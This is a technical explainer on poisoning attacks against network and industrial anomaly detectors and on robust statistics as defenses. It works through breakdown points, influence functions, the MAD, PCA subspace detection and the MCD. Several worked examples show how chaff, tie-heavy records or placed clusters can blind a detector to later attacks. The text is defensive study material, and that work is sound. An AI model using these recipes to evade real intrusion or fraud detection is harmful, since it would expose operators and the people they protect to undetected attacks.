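# Robust statistics and ensembles as defenses against poisoned training data in anomaly detectors

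## How anomaly detectors learn from untrusted data

An anomaly detector learns a model of normal data and flags whatever departs from it. Network operators use anomaly detectors to find attacks in their traffic, banks to find fraud, and industrial plants to find tampering with pumps and valves. The approach is attractive because examples of ordinary operation are much easier to collect than examples of attacks. But the ordinary examples are recorded from a working system, and outsiders can often influence what is recorded. For example, anyone who sends traffic across a network can add to its detector's training data.

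Poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the learned model serves the attacker. Some defenses leave the data unchanged and change how the model learns, so that a minority of bad points has little effect on it. Robust statistics replace estimates that outliers easily distort, such as the mean, with more resistant ones, such as the median. Ensemble methods train many models on different samples of the data and combine their outputs.

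### From training data to alarms

An operator collects records from a period that seems normal, and the program fits a model to them. The model may be an average with a spread around it, a boundary around most of the records, or a neural network that compresses each record and rebuilds it. The fitted model gives every new record a score, such as its distance from the average or the error in the rebuilt copy. Scores above a threshold raise an alarm. The threshold comes either from a formula that assumes a particular distribution for normal data or from tests on labeled records.

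Operators retrain anomaly detectors because normal behavior changes over time. In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) assumed that the network detector he studied was retrained each week on the previous week's traffic. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says that industrial plants also retrain their detectors, and that an attacker can exploit this by imitating the signals of corrupted sensors while the detector is learning. A later attack that produces those signals then looks normal to the detector.

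Bad data can also enter a training set without an attacker touching the running system. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems under Training-Time Data*, list the sources of a typical industrial training set: exports from the plant's data archive, old sensor traces, alarm logs and operators' notes. A missing label or a misaligned time window can cause an attack to be recorded as normal operation. Someone who breaks into the archive can alter stored values directly. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, observe that real datasets often contain unnoticed or mislabeled anomalies.

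The general word for all this is contamination: training data that does not come from the normal process, whether by accident or by attack. The contamination fraction, written ε, is its share of the training set. (Papers count it differently. Ozbek and colleagues state their budgets relative to the clean data, so adding 10% of attack records gives an ε of about 9.1%.)

### Counting the errors

A false negative is an attack that raises no alarm, and a false positive is an alarm at something normal. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 records, 20 of them from attacks:

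| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Normal | 49 | 931 | 980 |

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of attacks that raise no alarm, here 5 of 20, or 25%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal records that raise an alarm, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Even at an FPR of 5%, 49 of the 64 alarms are false, because normal records are far more common than attacks.

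The F1 score reflects this. It is twice the number of attacks caught, divided by the sum of that number, the false alarms and the missed attacks. Here it is 30 / (30 + 49 + 5), or 0.36, where a perfect detector scores 1. F1 also depends on how common attacks are in the test set. With the same two error rates and 12% attack records, roughly the proportion in the water-treatment data that Ozbek and colleagues used, F1 would be about 0.71. Comparing F1 scores across datasets is therefore risky.

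FNR, FPR and F1 all depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of attacks caught against the FPR for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it as one number, which is 1 for perfect separation and ½ for guessing. The AUC equals the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random normal record. It is useful for comparing detectors, but an operator has to pick one threshold. Poison that pushed the threshold far too high without changing the order of the scores would suppress the alarms and leave the AUC unchanged.

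### What the attacker wants

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) classifies attackers by the type of error they want to cause. Integrity attacks aim to cause false negatives so that something harmful gets through, while availability attacks aim to cause false positives so that the detector blocks legitimate activity. The paper's example of an availability attack is a merchant who wants a filter to treat a competitor's sales traffic as an intrusion. Users who notice the false alarms may also stop using the detector.

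Rubinstein, in *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, measured one poisoning attack that raises false positives and one that raises false negatives. When attack messages full of ordinary words made up 1% of a spam filter's training set, the filter's false positive rate rose to 40%. In a network traffic detector, chaff (extra traffic that an attacker injects during training to distort the model) that increased the volume by only 10% multiplied the false negative rate by seven. Only the traffic detector is strictly an anomaly detector, because the spam filter learns from labeled examples of both kinds of mail.

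Sources categorize poisoning attacks differently. NIST uses "availability" for poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance, and it classifies the industrial sensor attack as an availability attack even though its purpose is to make real attacks go undetected. Under the definitions of Barreno and colleagues, it would be an integrity attack.

A small poisoned fraction ε does not guarantee small harm. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in neural-network intrusion detectors by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data, or one record in 100,000. A backdoor makes the model err only on inputs that carry a chosen trigger, so performance on clean inputs stayed close to normal, and an average error rate would barely reflect the attack.

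### The PCA subspace detector

Much of the work on poisoned anomaly detectors uses as its test case a design from *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies*, a 2004 paper by Lakhina, Crovella and Diot. The design is meant to find sudden surges of traffic in a backbone network, which joins cities or countries over long distances. A flow here is all the traffic that enters the network at one point and leaves at another. Each link carries many flows, so a surge that is obvious in its own flow may barely show on any single link.

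Their method begins with a table Y of link traffic, with one row for each ten-minute interval and one column for each link. A week gives 1,008 rows. Abilene, a US academic network, had 41 links, and Sprint's European network had 49. After subtracting each column's average, they applied principal component analysis (PCA). PCA represents a direction as a list of weights, one per link, scaled to length 1. The first principal component v₁ is the direction along which the rows vary most, which is the v that maximizes ‖Yv‖. The second is the direction of greatest variation that remains after removing the first, and so on. Traffic on all links rises and falls with the time of day, so three or four components captured the vast majority of the variance.

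The next step is to choose K, the number of components that count as normal. Lakhina and colleagues checked the components in order and stopped at the first whose time series moved more than three standard deviations from its mean. They treated that component and all later ones as anomalous. This gave K = 4 in each of their three weeks of data.

Let P be the matrix whose columns are the first K components. For a centered row of measurements y, the product PPᵀy is the part of the traffic that the model accounts for, and the residual is the rest:

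r = y − PPᵀy

The squared prediction error (SPE) is ‖r‖², the squared length of the residual. The detector raises an alarm when the SPE exceeds a threshold δ², for which Lakhina and colleagues used an older formula from industrial quality control, the Q-statistic:

δ² = φ₁ · [ c·√(2φ₂h²)/φ₁ + 1 + φ₂h(h − 1)/φ₁² ]^(1/h), with h = 1 − 2φ₁φ₃/(3φ₂²)

Here φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ are the sums of the training data's variances, squared variances and cubed variances along the components left out of the normal set. The constant c is the standard normal quantile for the chosen confidence level, which is 3.09 for 99.9%. Everything else in the formula comes from the training data, so poisoned data can shift the threshold as well as the components.

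If normal traffic follows a multivariate Gaussian distribution, a 99.9% threshold gives one false alarm per thousand normal intervals. Lakhina and colleagues thought this assumption reasonable but had not examined it closely. To count errors, they decided which surges were real by fitting smooth daily and weekly cycles to each flow. By that standard, the detector caught all 9 large anomalies in one Sprint week, with 1 false alarm in 999 normal intervals. It caught 7 of 11 in the other Sprint week, with no false alarms in 997 normal intervals, and 5 of 6 on Abilene, with 10 false alarms in 1,002. The Abilene false alarm rate is ten times the nominal rate, though they attributed part of the excess to noisy data and imperfect labels.

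Nelson later found that the residuals had longer tails than a Gaussian distribution. For ordinary PCA this hardly mattered in practice, because a threshold from a heavier-tailed distribution was almost the same as the Gaussian one.

### How extra variance hides an attack

PCA finds the directions of greatest variance in the data, whatever causes that variance. Lakhina and colleagues had already noticed that the normal components therefore align with the flows that vary most, which makes a surge of a given size harder to detect in those flows. Nelson measured this effect with the residual rate, the growth in the length of the residual for each unit of traffic added to a flow. On clean Abilene data, the median rate was above 1 for 99% of flows (it can exceed 1 because a flow usually crosses several links). Two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles had rates so low that large attacks along them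 could go undetected even without poisoning.

An attacker can create the same blind spot elsewhere by sending chaff along the flow he plans to attack later. For example, a hypothetical network has two links, A and B, each carrying one flow, and K = 1. Before the poisoning, traffic on A has a variance of 100, traffic on B has a variance of 10, and the two are uncorrelated. The attacker then sends chaff over B, mostly when A is busy.

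| | Clean training data | With chaff on B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance on A | 100 | 100 |
| Variance on B | 10 | 170 |
| Covariance of A and B | 0 | 120 |
| First component (weight on A, weight on B) | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Variance left in the residual | 10 | 10 |
| Q-statistic threshold at 99.9% | 112 | 112 |
| SPE when an attack lifts B by 15 | 225 | 81 |

On the clean data, the first component points along A, so an attack that raises B 15 units above its average lies entirely in the residual. Its SPE is 15² = 225, twice the threshold. The chaff turns the first component most of the way towards B. The same attack then leaves a residual of only 0.6 × 15 = 9, so its SPE is 81 and the detector raises no alarm. The smallest surge on B that the detector can catch grows from 10.6 units to 17.6.

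The attack depends on the irregular part of the chaff. Chaff that tracked link A perfectly would also rotate the component, but the residual variance would shrink along with the attack's residual. The threshold would then fall, and the attacker would gain almost nothing.

The PCA detector assumes that its training data is free of malice, as Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) point out in *Integrity Attack Case Study*, so it has no protection against poisoning. Retraining also helps a patient attacker, who can start with a little chaff and add more each week, so that each new model accepts the slightly larger amount that follows. Nelson tested a detector named ANTIDOTE as a remedy. It looks for directions that maximize a robust measure of spread instead of the variance.

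### Removing bad data or tolerating it

ANTIDOTE trains on all the data it receives. The alternative is to find suspect records and delete them before training, which NIST calls "data sanitization". NIST uses the term "robust training" for changes to the learning algorithm.

Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, argue for deletion. Their method trains a small autoencoder (a network that compresses and rebuilds its input), tracks how closely each record matches its rebuilt copy during the early rounds of training, and discards the records whose histories are unusual. Cleaning raised F1 by an average of 11.2% across 8 models and 10 datasets. They object to tolerant learners because a defense written into one model's training objective does not carry over to another model, and because most such defenses require operators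 to know ε beforehand, which they rarely do. The second objection is serious and applies to several methods in later sections.

Deletion, however, works only if bad records look different from good ones, and a careful attacker will try to make them look the same. It can also discard rare but legitimate behavior, a drawback that Masakuna and colleagues acknowledge and accept. A tolerant learner instead limits the influence of any small group of records, so it does not have to decide which ones are bad. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since giving a record zero weight in effect deletes it. Robust statistics and ensembles, covered in the following sections, mostly work by tolerance.

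### Kinds of evidence

A proof can cover every possible kind of poisoned data up to a stated fraction of the training set, but it usually bounds an estimate rather than the number of missed attacks. The breakdown point, for example, is the smallest fraction of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from its clean value. Below that fraction, the estimate stays finite but can still move far enough to let an attack through.

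Recorded traffic tests whether a method can cope with irregular real behavior, but the researcher does not control any contamination it contains, and the recorded behavior does not change in response to the defense. In a simulated attack, the researcher controls the amount of poisoned data and can plot the damage against it. The curve applies only to the simulated attack, and a better-designed attack may do more harm with less poisoned data.

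Benchmarks test many detectors in nearly the same way, so they are the best source for comparing the detectors' drawbacks and losses. Ozbek and colleagues, for example, ran 11 detectors on recordings from one water-treatment testbed at four levels of contamination, from 1% to 10%. Ten of the detectors scored single records from the same split of the data. The eleventh, a neural network that scores windows of 30 consecutive records, had its own training block and test set, so its error rates are not strictly comparable with the others. The researchers did not tailor the contamination to any of the detectors and describe it as weaker than an optimized attack, so a good result is not evidence that a detector is safe against an attacker who knows the defense.

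Only attacks designed against a particular defense test it directly. If such an attack succeeds, the defense has a real weakness, at least under the access and knowledge that the attack assumes. A failed attack is weaker evidence that the defense works, because the next attempt may be better. NIST notes that research on a related problem, inputs altered to fool a trained model, has a history of defenses that looked good against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

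## What the breakdown point and the influence function prove

Proofs about robust estimators rest on a model of bad data that the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964. Let F be the distribution of normal records. The training data then come from the mixture

G = (1 − ε)F + εH

where H can be any distribution at all. Each record comes from the normal process with probability 1 − ε and from H with probability ε. Huber had gross errors of measurement in mind, and statisticians still call this the gross-error model. It carries over to security because, as Nelson explains, they bound the effect of the unknown source by assuming that it is hostile. In effect, the attacker chooses H.

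Frank Hampel introduced both the influence function and the breakdown point in his 1968 thesis. The influence function measures how fast an estimate starts to move when the contaminated fraction ε is tiny, far below the breakdown point.

### The breakdown point of the mean and the median

Most work now uses a version for finite samples, which Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, credit to Donoho (1982) and to Donoho and Huber (1983). Take a training set X of n numbers, and let an attacker replace any k of them with values of his choice to give a new set X′. The breakdown point of an estimator T at X is

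ε*(T, X) = (1/n) · min{ k : sup |T(X′) − T(X)| = ∞ }

where the supremum (sup) is the worst that the attacker can do with k replacements.

Corrupting one record (k = 1) is enough to move the mean arbitrarily far. Adding a to one of n records moves the mean by a/n, and the attacker can make a as large as they want. The breakdown point is therefore 1/n, which is 0.1% for a thousand records and approaches zero as the training set grows.

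The median holds out much longer. Suppose n is odd and the attacker replaces (n − 1)/2 records, one short of a majority. To lift the median above every remaining original record, he would need (n + 1)/2 records up there, and he does not have them. The median therefore stays between the smallest and the largest original value. With one more record he has a majority and can put the median anywhere. The breakdown point is (n + 1)/(2n), or about one half. (Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, counts the largest fraction that an estimator survives instead of the smallest that breaks it, which gives 0 for the mean. The two conventions differ by one record.)

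One half is also the highest breakdown point that any reasonable estimate of the center can achieve, where "reasonable" means that adding a constant a to every record adds a to the estimate. Suppose the attacker adds a to half of the records. Subtracting a from every record in the resulting set gives a second set, in which the altered half is back to its original values and the other half is a too low. Each set differs from the original in only half of its records. The estimates on the two sets differ by exactly a, so at least one of them is a/2 or more away from the original estimate. Since a can be arbitrarily large, changing half of the records can move the estimate arbitrarily far.

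### The influence function

Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treats the influence function as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. It is the gross-error model with all of H concentrated at one point x:

IF(x; T, F) = lim as ε → 0 of [ T((1 − ε)F + εΔₓ) − T(F) ] / ε

Here Δₓ is the distribution that always produces the value x. When a small fraction ε of the data is poison at x, the estimate shifts by about ε times the influence function at x.

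When a fraction ε of the training records are poisoned with value x and the rest have mean μ, the contaminated mean is (1 − ε)μ + εx, which differs from μ by ε(x − μ). Dividing this shift by ε gives the influence function of the mean, x − μ, which grows without limit as x moves away from μ.

For the median, let F be the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and Φ(m) the share of it below m. Suppose the poison lies above the center. The new median m has half of all the records below it, all of them clean, so (1 − ε)Φ(m) = ½. For small ε this gives Φ(m) ≈ ½ + ε/2. The normal density at the center is 0.399, so m ≈ (ε/2)/0.399 = 1.25ε. The influence function is therefore +1.25 for any x above the median and −1.25 for any x below it.

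If 1% of the records are at 10, the mean shifts by 0.1 and the median by about 0.013. If the same records are at 1,000, the mean shifts by 10 and the median still by about 0.013. A record at 1 shifts the median as much as a record at a million, so the attacker can use modest values as effectively as extreme ones.

### Estimating the spread

A detector also needs a measure of how widely normal records vary. *Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw, 2019) shows that the influence function of the standard deviation at the standard normal distribution is (x² − 1)/2, so distant records distort the standard deviation even more than they distort the mean. A single record can make the standard deviation arbitrarily large, so its breakdown point is also 1/n.

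The usual robust substitute is the median absolute deviation (MAD):

MAD = median of |xᵢ − median(X)|

Half of a normal distribution lies within 0.6745 standard deviations of its center, so multiplying the MAD by 1/0.6745, or 1.4826, makes it match the standard deviation on clean normal data. Another substitute is the interquartile range (IQR), the distance between the points that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the data. The table gives large-sample values at the standard normal distribution, with the IQR and the MAD rescaled. The figures for the three measures of spread are Rousseeuw's.

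| Estimator | Breakdown point | Largest influence |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | unlimited |
| Median | 50% | 1.25 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | unlimited |
| IQR | 25% | 1.17 |
| MAD | 50% | 1.17 |

The IQR and the MAD have the same influence function, so a small amount of contamination affects them equally. But an attacker who controls a quarter of the records can make the IQR fail, because placing those records at the top of the range gives control of the upper quartile. Rousseeuw prefers the MAD for this reason. An estimator that is barely affected by one bad record may still fail when there are many, so the influence function and the breakdown point cannot substitute for each other.

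An estimate of spread can also fail by collapsing to zero. A detector divides by the spread, so a collapse sends scores to infinity and sets off alarms at ordinary records. When the data contain repeated values, changing far fewer than 50% of them can cause a collapse. Davies and Gather give a sample of 11 numbers in which the value 1.3 occurs five times. Changing one other number to 1.3 makes six of the 11 identical, so the MAD becomes zero. Its breakdown point at that sample is therefore 1/11. No estimator of spread that rescales with the data can have a breakdown point above 3/11 at that sample, and a version of the MAD that allows for ties reaches that limit.

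Security data contain many ties. Suppose a detector counts failed logins per minute, and 490 of its 1,000 training minutes have none. If someone who can edit the stored records sets another 11 minutes to zero, the median and the MAD both become zero, and a minute with a single failed login gets an infinite score. The poison is 1.1% of the data, and every poisoned record looks normal.

### How outliers hide one another

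Suppose that normal records follow a standard normal distribution and that an attacker makes 10% of the training set equal to 10. The mean becomes 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. The average squared value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9, so the variance is 10.9 − 1² = 9.9 and the standard deviation is 3.15. The poisoned records are then (10 − 1)/3.15 = 2.9 standard deviations from the mean, so a rule that flags records more than three standard deviations away misses them.

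The median now satisfies 0.9 × Φ(m) = 0.5, which gives m = 0.14. Half of all records lie within 0.772 of m, so the rescaled MAD is 1.4826 × 0.772 = 1.14. The poison's score is (10 − 0.14)/1.14, or about 8.6.

| | Clean data | 10% of records at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 3.15 |
| Upper alarm limit (mean + 3 standard deviations) | 3 | 10.4 |
| Score of a record at 10 | 10 | 2.9 |
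| Median | 0 | 0.14 |
| Rescaled MAD | 1 | 1.14 |
| Upper alarm limit (median + 3 rescaled MADs) | 3 | 3.6 |
| Score of a record at 10 | 10 | 8.6 |

This is masking: outliers hide one another by inflating the estimated spread. Moving the poison further out would not expose it. A share ε of the records at distance a from the clean mean gets the score

a · √[ (1 − ε) / (1 + εa²) ]

which rises with a but never reaches √[(1 − ε)/ε]. For ε = 10% that ceiling is exactly 3, so a cluster holding a tenth of the data cannot trigger a three-sigma rule at any distance.

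The same arithmetic explains Rousseeuw's example of the logarithms of ten people's incomes. Nine lie between 9.5 and 10.5, and the tenth is 15.2, but its ordinary score is only 2.8. The highest possible score for a single outlier among n records is (n − 1)/√n, which is 2.85 for ten records, so the three-sigma rule could not have flagged that income whatever its value. With the median and the rescaled IQR, the score is 31. Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, reports that breakdown points alone had explained how various rules for rejecting outliers behave, including some unexpectedly bad results.

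A smaller amount of poison is easier to detect, but it can still hide a later attack. If 1% of the training records have a value of 1,000, they score about 9.9, and an operator who checked the training set would find them. If nobody checks, the upper alarm limit rises to about 309, and a later attack with a value of 100 raises no alarm.

### A robust center with a fragile threshold

Poison can also corrupt the threshold, so replacing the mean and standard deviation with robust estimates does not make the whole detector robust. A convenient way to set the threshold is to score every training record and use the empirical 1 − β quantile, which leaves a share β of the training scores above it. The operator chooses β as the false positive rate they can accept.

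With 10,000 training records and β = 1%, the threshold is the 101st highest score. An attacker who replaces 100 records can raise it to the highest clean score but no higher, while one who replaces 101 can raise it as high as he likes. The breakdown point of the threshold is therefore about β, here 1%, even if the scores come from a median and a MAD that tolerate almost 50% contamination. A stricter limit on false alarms lowers the breakdown point, so at β = 0.1% the attacker needs to replace only 11 of the 10,000 records.

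An attacker can defeat the threshold without using extreme values. Replaying the planned attack in slightly more than a share β of the training records raises the threshold to the attack's own score or higher. Smaller shares of poison also raise the threshold, but by a limited amount. For standard normal records scored by their distance from the center, the clean threshold at β = 1% is 2.58. Extreme poison raises it to 2.81 when the poisoned share ε is 0.5% and to 3.29 when ε is 0.9%.

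The alternative is to compute the threshold from the median and the MAD, for example as the median plus or minus three rescaled MADs. This threshold stays finite until nearly half of the data are bad (ties aside). But the multiplier of three depends on an assumption about the distribution's tails, which the median and the MAD do not measure. On normal data, three rescaled MADs give a false positive rate of 0.27%. On data from a Laplace distribution, which is also symmetric but has heavier tails, the rate is 4.6%.

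Nelson ran into this problem with his robust PCA detector. The Q-statistic would have flagged too much normal traffic based on that detector's residuals, whereas a threshold based on the Laplace distribution was reasonable. Skewed data cause similar trouble. Rousseeuw shows that the standard boxplot rule, which flags anything more than 1.5 IQRs beyond the quartiles, is inaccurate for the lengths of hospital stays because most are short and a few are very long. A corrected rule adjusts the limits with a robust measure of skewness that has a breakdown point of 25%.

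A threshold cannot fully adapt to the shape of the tail in the training data and also fully resist poison there. If 2% of the training records form a distant cluster, they may come from a legitimate nightly backup. A rule that guarantees a false positive rate of at most 1% for every distribution of normal records therefore has to place its threshold beyond them, and it has to do the same when an attacker fabricates an identical cluster. To exclude the fabricated cluster, the operator needs knowledge from outside the training data, such as a reliable clean sample or a good reason to assume a particular tail shape.

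### Damage below the breakdown point

An attacker usually works somewhere between a trace of contamination and the breakdown point. The maximum-bias curve covers the whole range:

maxbias(ε) = sup over H of |T((1 − ε)F + εH) − T(F)|

The slope of the maximum bias curve at ε = 0 is the largest absolute value of the influence function, and the curve rises to infinity at the breakdown point. For the median of standard normal data, solving the earlier equation (1 − ε)Φ(m) = ½ for m gives the maximum bias, Φ⁻¹(1/(2 − 2ε)).

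The next table compares this with the straight-line estimate from the influence function. It also gives the upper alarm limit (the median plus three rescaled MADs) when all the poison lies far out on one side. The values in the last column hold if later attack records follow a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1.

| ε | Shift of median, straight-line estimate | Largest shift of median | Upper alarm limit | False negative rate |
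|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 16% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.0 | 17% |
| 5% | 0.06 | 0.07 | 3.3 | 23% |
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.14 | 3.6 | 34% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.32 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 30% | 0.38 | 0.57 | 6.1 | 98% |
| 40% | 0.50 | 0.97 | 9.6 | 100% |

Contamination of 30% is well below the breakdown points of both the median and the MAD, but the detector still misses 98% of these attacks. At 10%, it misses twice as many as it does with clean data. Most of the damage comes from the MAD, because the limit multiplies any error in the estimated spread by three.

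It takes more poison to make a detector useless when the attacks stand out further. An attack that always produced a value of 4 would go undetected once ε passed about 15%, while one that produced 9 would be detected until ε reached nearly 40%. The breakdown point cannot reflect this difference because it doesn't take the attacks into account. An alarm limit based on the mean and standard deviation is still far worse, because the attacker can raise it as high as he wants at any ε above zero.

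Hampel introduced the breakdown point to indicate how far linear extrapolation from the influence function can be trusted. His rule of thumb is that the extrapolation is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and usable somewhat beyond half of it. This is a little generous for the bias of the median. At ε = 25%, half of the median's breakdown point, the extrapolation gives 0.31, while the true maximum is 0.43.

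Two methods with the same breakdown point can also perform quite differently when contamination is below it. *The identification of multiple outliers* (1993) compares rules based on robust statistics with outward testing, another way of flagging several outliers. Both have the highest possible breakdown points, but the robust rules perform better in the worst case. Loh calls the breakdown point "a very rough notion" that has nothing to do with the distribution of the data. It is useful for ruling methods out, since a breakdown point of zero is a serious defect in a detector that learns from untrusted data, but a breakdown point of 50% is much weaker evidence in a method's favor.

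### What security researchers took from robust statistics

Nelson, who co-authored the classification of attacks with Barreno and colleagues, proposed using breakdown points and influence functions to assess how easily an attacker could poison an existing system and to choose a replacement. Ideally, he writes, a learner should have a high breakdown point and a bounded influence function. He builds on two papers from 2004. Wagner observed that a single malicious or broken sensor can distort the result when a sensor network's readings are combined in common ways, such as taking the mean, and he identified robust alternatives. Christmann and Steinwart studied a broad family of learning methods, and their results suggest that certain common loss functions give a bounded influence function when combined with regularization (a penalty on complicated models). Nelson noted in 2010 that these techniques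 were still not widely used in machine learning.

A worst-case proof assumes that the attacker controls at most a fraction ε of the training data, but it doesn't prevent the attacker from controlling more. Someone who can easily send traffic may be able to supply most of the records in a quiet hour. An operator therefore needs a separate reason why the attacker's share must be small, such as a limit on how many records each customer can contribute.

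The gross-error model also measures contamination by the fraction of records that are bad, regardless of how bad each one is. Chaff on a network adds to the traffic already measured in each ten-minute interval rather than arriving as separate records. An attacker who sends a little chaff in every interval has therefore altered 100% of the records, and a 50% breakdown point then guarantees nothing. The median would still move by no more than the largest amount added to any interval, but that follows from a different argument. Hampel considers the gross-error model too narrow in theory for such reasons, although he thinks it captures the most important departures from an ideal model. His original definition of the breakdown point used the Prohorov distance between distributions, which allows for small changes to every record as well as large changes to a few.

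A theorem of Kearns and Li, which Nelson cites, concerns the error rate rather than an estimate, though it applies to learners trained on labeled examples. An attacker who controls 0.05/1.05, or 4.8%, of the examples can in general prevent such a learner from reaching an error rate of 5%. That is less than a tenth of the contamination that the median can withstand.

The proofs also assume that the clean records share one stable distribution. Traffic rises by day and falls at night, so the median for a whole week may not describe either period, and the MAD around it may be wide enough to hide a large surge at 3 a.m. Even with a separate median and MAD for each hour and each link, a detector that checks one measurement at a time can miss an attack that keeps every measurement within its usual range. For example, heavy traffic on one link may be normal when a neighboring link is also busy but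 suspicious when the neighboring link is idle. To detect such an attack, the detector must estimate how the measurements vary together, and an attacker can poison that estimate too.

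## Robust covariance estimates for distance-based intrusion detectors

A detector that takes correlations into account estimates two things from its training data: a center μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each measurement and the covariance of each pair. It can then score a record x by its Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √[ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ]

The distance d(x) extends counting standard deviations from the mean. A deviation of a given length adds more to the distance in directions where normal records vary less. If p measurements follow a Gaussian distribution, d(x)² follows a chi-square distribution with p degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of p independent squared standard normal values. The usual rule raises an alarm when d(x)² exceeds the 97.5% point of that distribution, so 2.5% of normal records raise false alarms. With two measurements,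 the cutoff is 7.38 for d(x)² and 2.72 for d(x), and the points at that distance form an ellipse around the center.

### How poison tilts the ellipse

Suppose traffic on links A and B each has mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. An attacker plans to push A 2.5 standard deviations above its mean while B is 1 below. A three-sigma rule on each link would miss the attack, but its Mahalanobis distance is 5.6, twice the cutoff. The attacker therefore makes 10% of the training records identical to the planned attack.

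| | Clean training data | 10% of records at (2.5, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Center | (0, 0) | (0.25, −0.10) |
| Variances of A and B | 1, 1 | 1.46, 0.99 |
| Correlation | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Angle of the ellipse's long axis | 45° | 32° |
| Distance of the attack (cutoff 2.72) | 5.6 | 2.6 |

The poison tilts the ellipse towards itself and makes its area 83% larger, so the ellipse now covers the attack.

This is masking in two dimensions. As with a single measurement, a cluster that holds a share ε of the data gets a squared distance below (1 − ε)/ε, however far away it lies. But the cutoff rises with the number of measurements, so smaller clusters can go undetected. A cluster needs about 12% of the data to escape detection at any distance with two measurements, 4.7% with ten, and 1.6% with the 41 links of the Abilene network.

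Accidental outliers can do the same. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) analyzed 13 chemical measurements on 59 Italian wines. Ordinary Mahalanobis distances flagged none of the wines, but distances based on a robust center and covariance showed seven clear outliers.

### The minimum covariance determinant

Their robust estimate was the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), which Rousseeuw introduced in 1984. Given n records, the user chooses h between n/2 and n, and the MCD is based on the h records whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant measures the volume of the ellipsoid around the records, so these are the h most tightly packed. A distant cluster of poisoned records would stretch the ellipsoid, so the best subset excludes it.

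Checking every subset of size h is impossible for all but tiny datasets. Rousseeuw and Van Driessen published an approximate algorithm, FAST-MCD, in 1999. It works as follows:

1. Draw p + 1 records at random and compute their mean and covariance. (If the determinant is zero, add records until it is positive.)
2. Measure the distance of all n records from that mean, using that covariance, and keep the h nearest.
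3. Compute the mean and covariance of those h records, measure all n distances again, and keep the h nearest. This is a concentration step.
4. Take two concentration steps from each of many random starts. Continue with the ten subsets that have the lowest determinants until they stop changing, and choose the best.
5. Multiply the winning covariance matrix by a consistency factor.
6. Discard the records beyond the chi-square cutoff and recompute the mean and covariance from the rest, with a second consistency factor.

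A concentration step never raises the determinant. Let S₁ be the covariance of the current subset. The squared distances within that subset average exactly p. The next subset has the h smallest distances, so their average is at most p. This average equals the trace of S₁⁻¹S₂, where S₂ is the covariance of the next subset, plus a nonnegative term for the movement of the mean. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the trace is at least p · (det S₂ / det S₁)^(1/p). Since the trace is also at most p, det S₂ cannot exceed det S₁. There are finitely many subsets, so the process must stop, but the algorithm needs many starts because it may stop at a subset that is not the best overall.

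The consistency factor corrects for the h innermost records varying less than the full dataset. With α = h/n, it is

c₀ = α / F(q)

where q is the α-quantile of the chi-square distribution with p degrees of freedom, and F is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with p + 2. For two measurements, c₀ is 1.86 at α = 0.75 and 3.26 at α = 0.5.

Reweighting (step 6) recovers much of the precision lost by using only h records. On clean Gaussian data with two measurements and α = 0.5, the raw MCD variances have an efficiency of 6%, according to Hubert and colleagues, so they need about 17 times as many records as the ordinary variances to be equally precise. Reweighting raises the efficiency to 45.5%. With ten measurements, it raises the efficiency from 20.5% to 82%.

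In the two-link example, the best subset at α = 0.75 contains none of the poison. After reweighting, the correlation is back to 0.8, the variances are about 4% too high, and the attack's distance is 5.5, which triggers the alarm again. The cutoff is still approximate, and Hubert and colleagues warn that it often flags too many records. For small samples, they recommend a cutoff based on an F-distribution.

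### What the subset size buys

The breakdown point of the MCD is

ε* = min(n − h + 1, h − k) / n

where k is the largest number of records that lie on one hyperplane (a line for two measurements, a plane for three). The first term is the number of bad records that would force at least one into every subset of size h. The second is the number that an attacker must add to a hyperplane to flatten the ellipsoid completely. If the data are continuous, k equals p. For a week of Abilene traffic, with 1,008 intervals and 41 links, the best choice is h = 525, which gives a breakdown point of 48%. Setting h to 756, or 75% of the records, lowers it to 25% but makes the estimate more precise. *Data-Adaptive Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation* (2026) proposes choosing h from the data itself, and tests the idea in simulations with 10% and 30% contamination.

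Repeated values make k much larger, so they weaken the MCD as they do the MAD. Suppose 60% of the training records contain no failed logins. Those records all lie on one hyperplane, so with h at 75% the breakdown point is at most 15%. An attacker who changes another 15% of the records to zero failed logins makes the MCD's estimated variance for that measurement zero. With h at 50%, the MCD fails even without an attacker.

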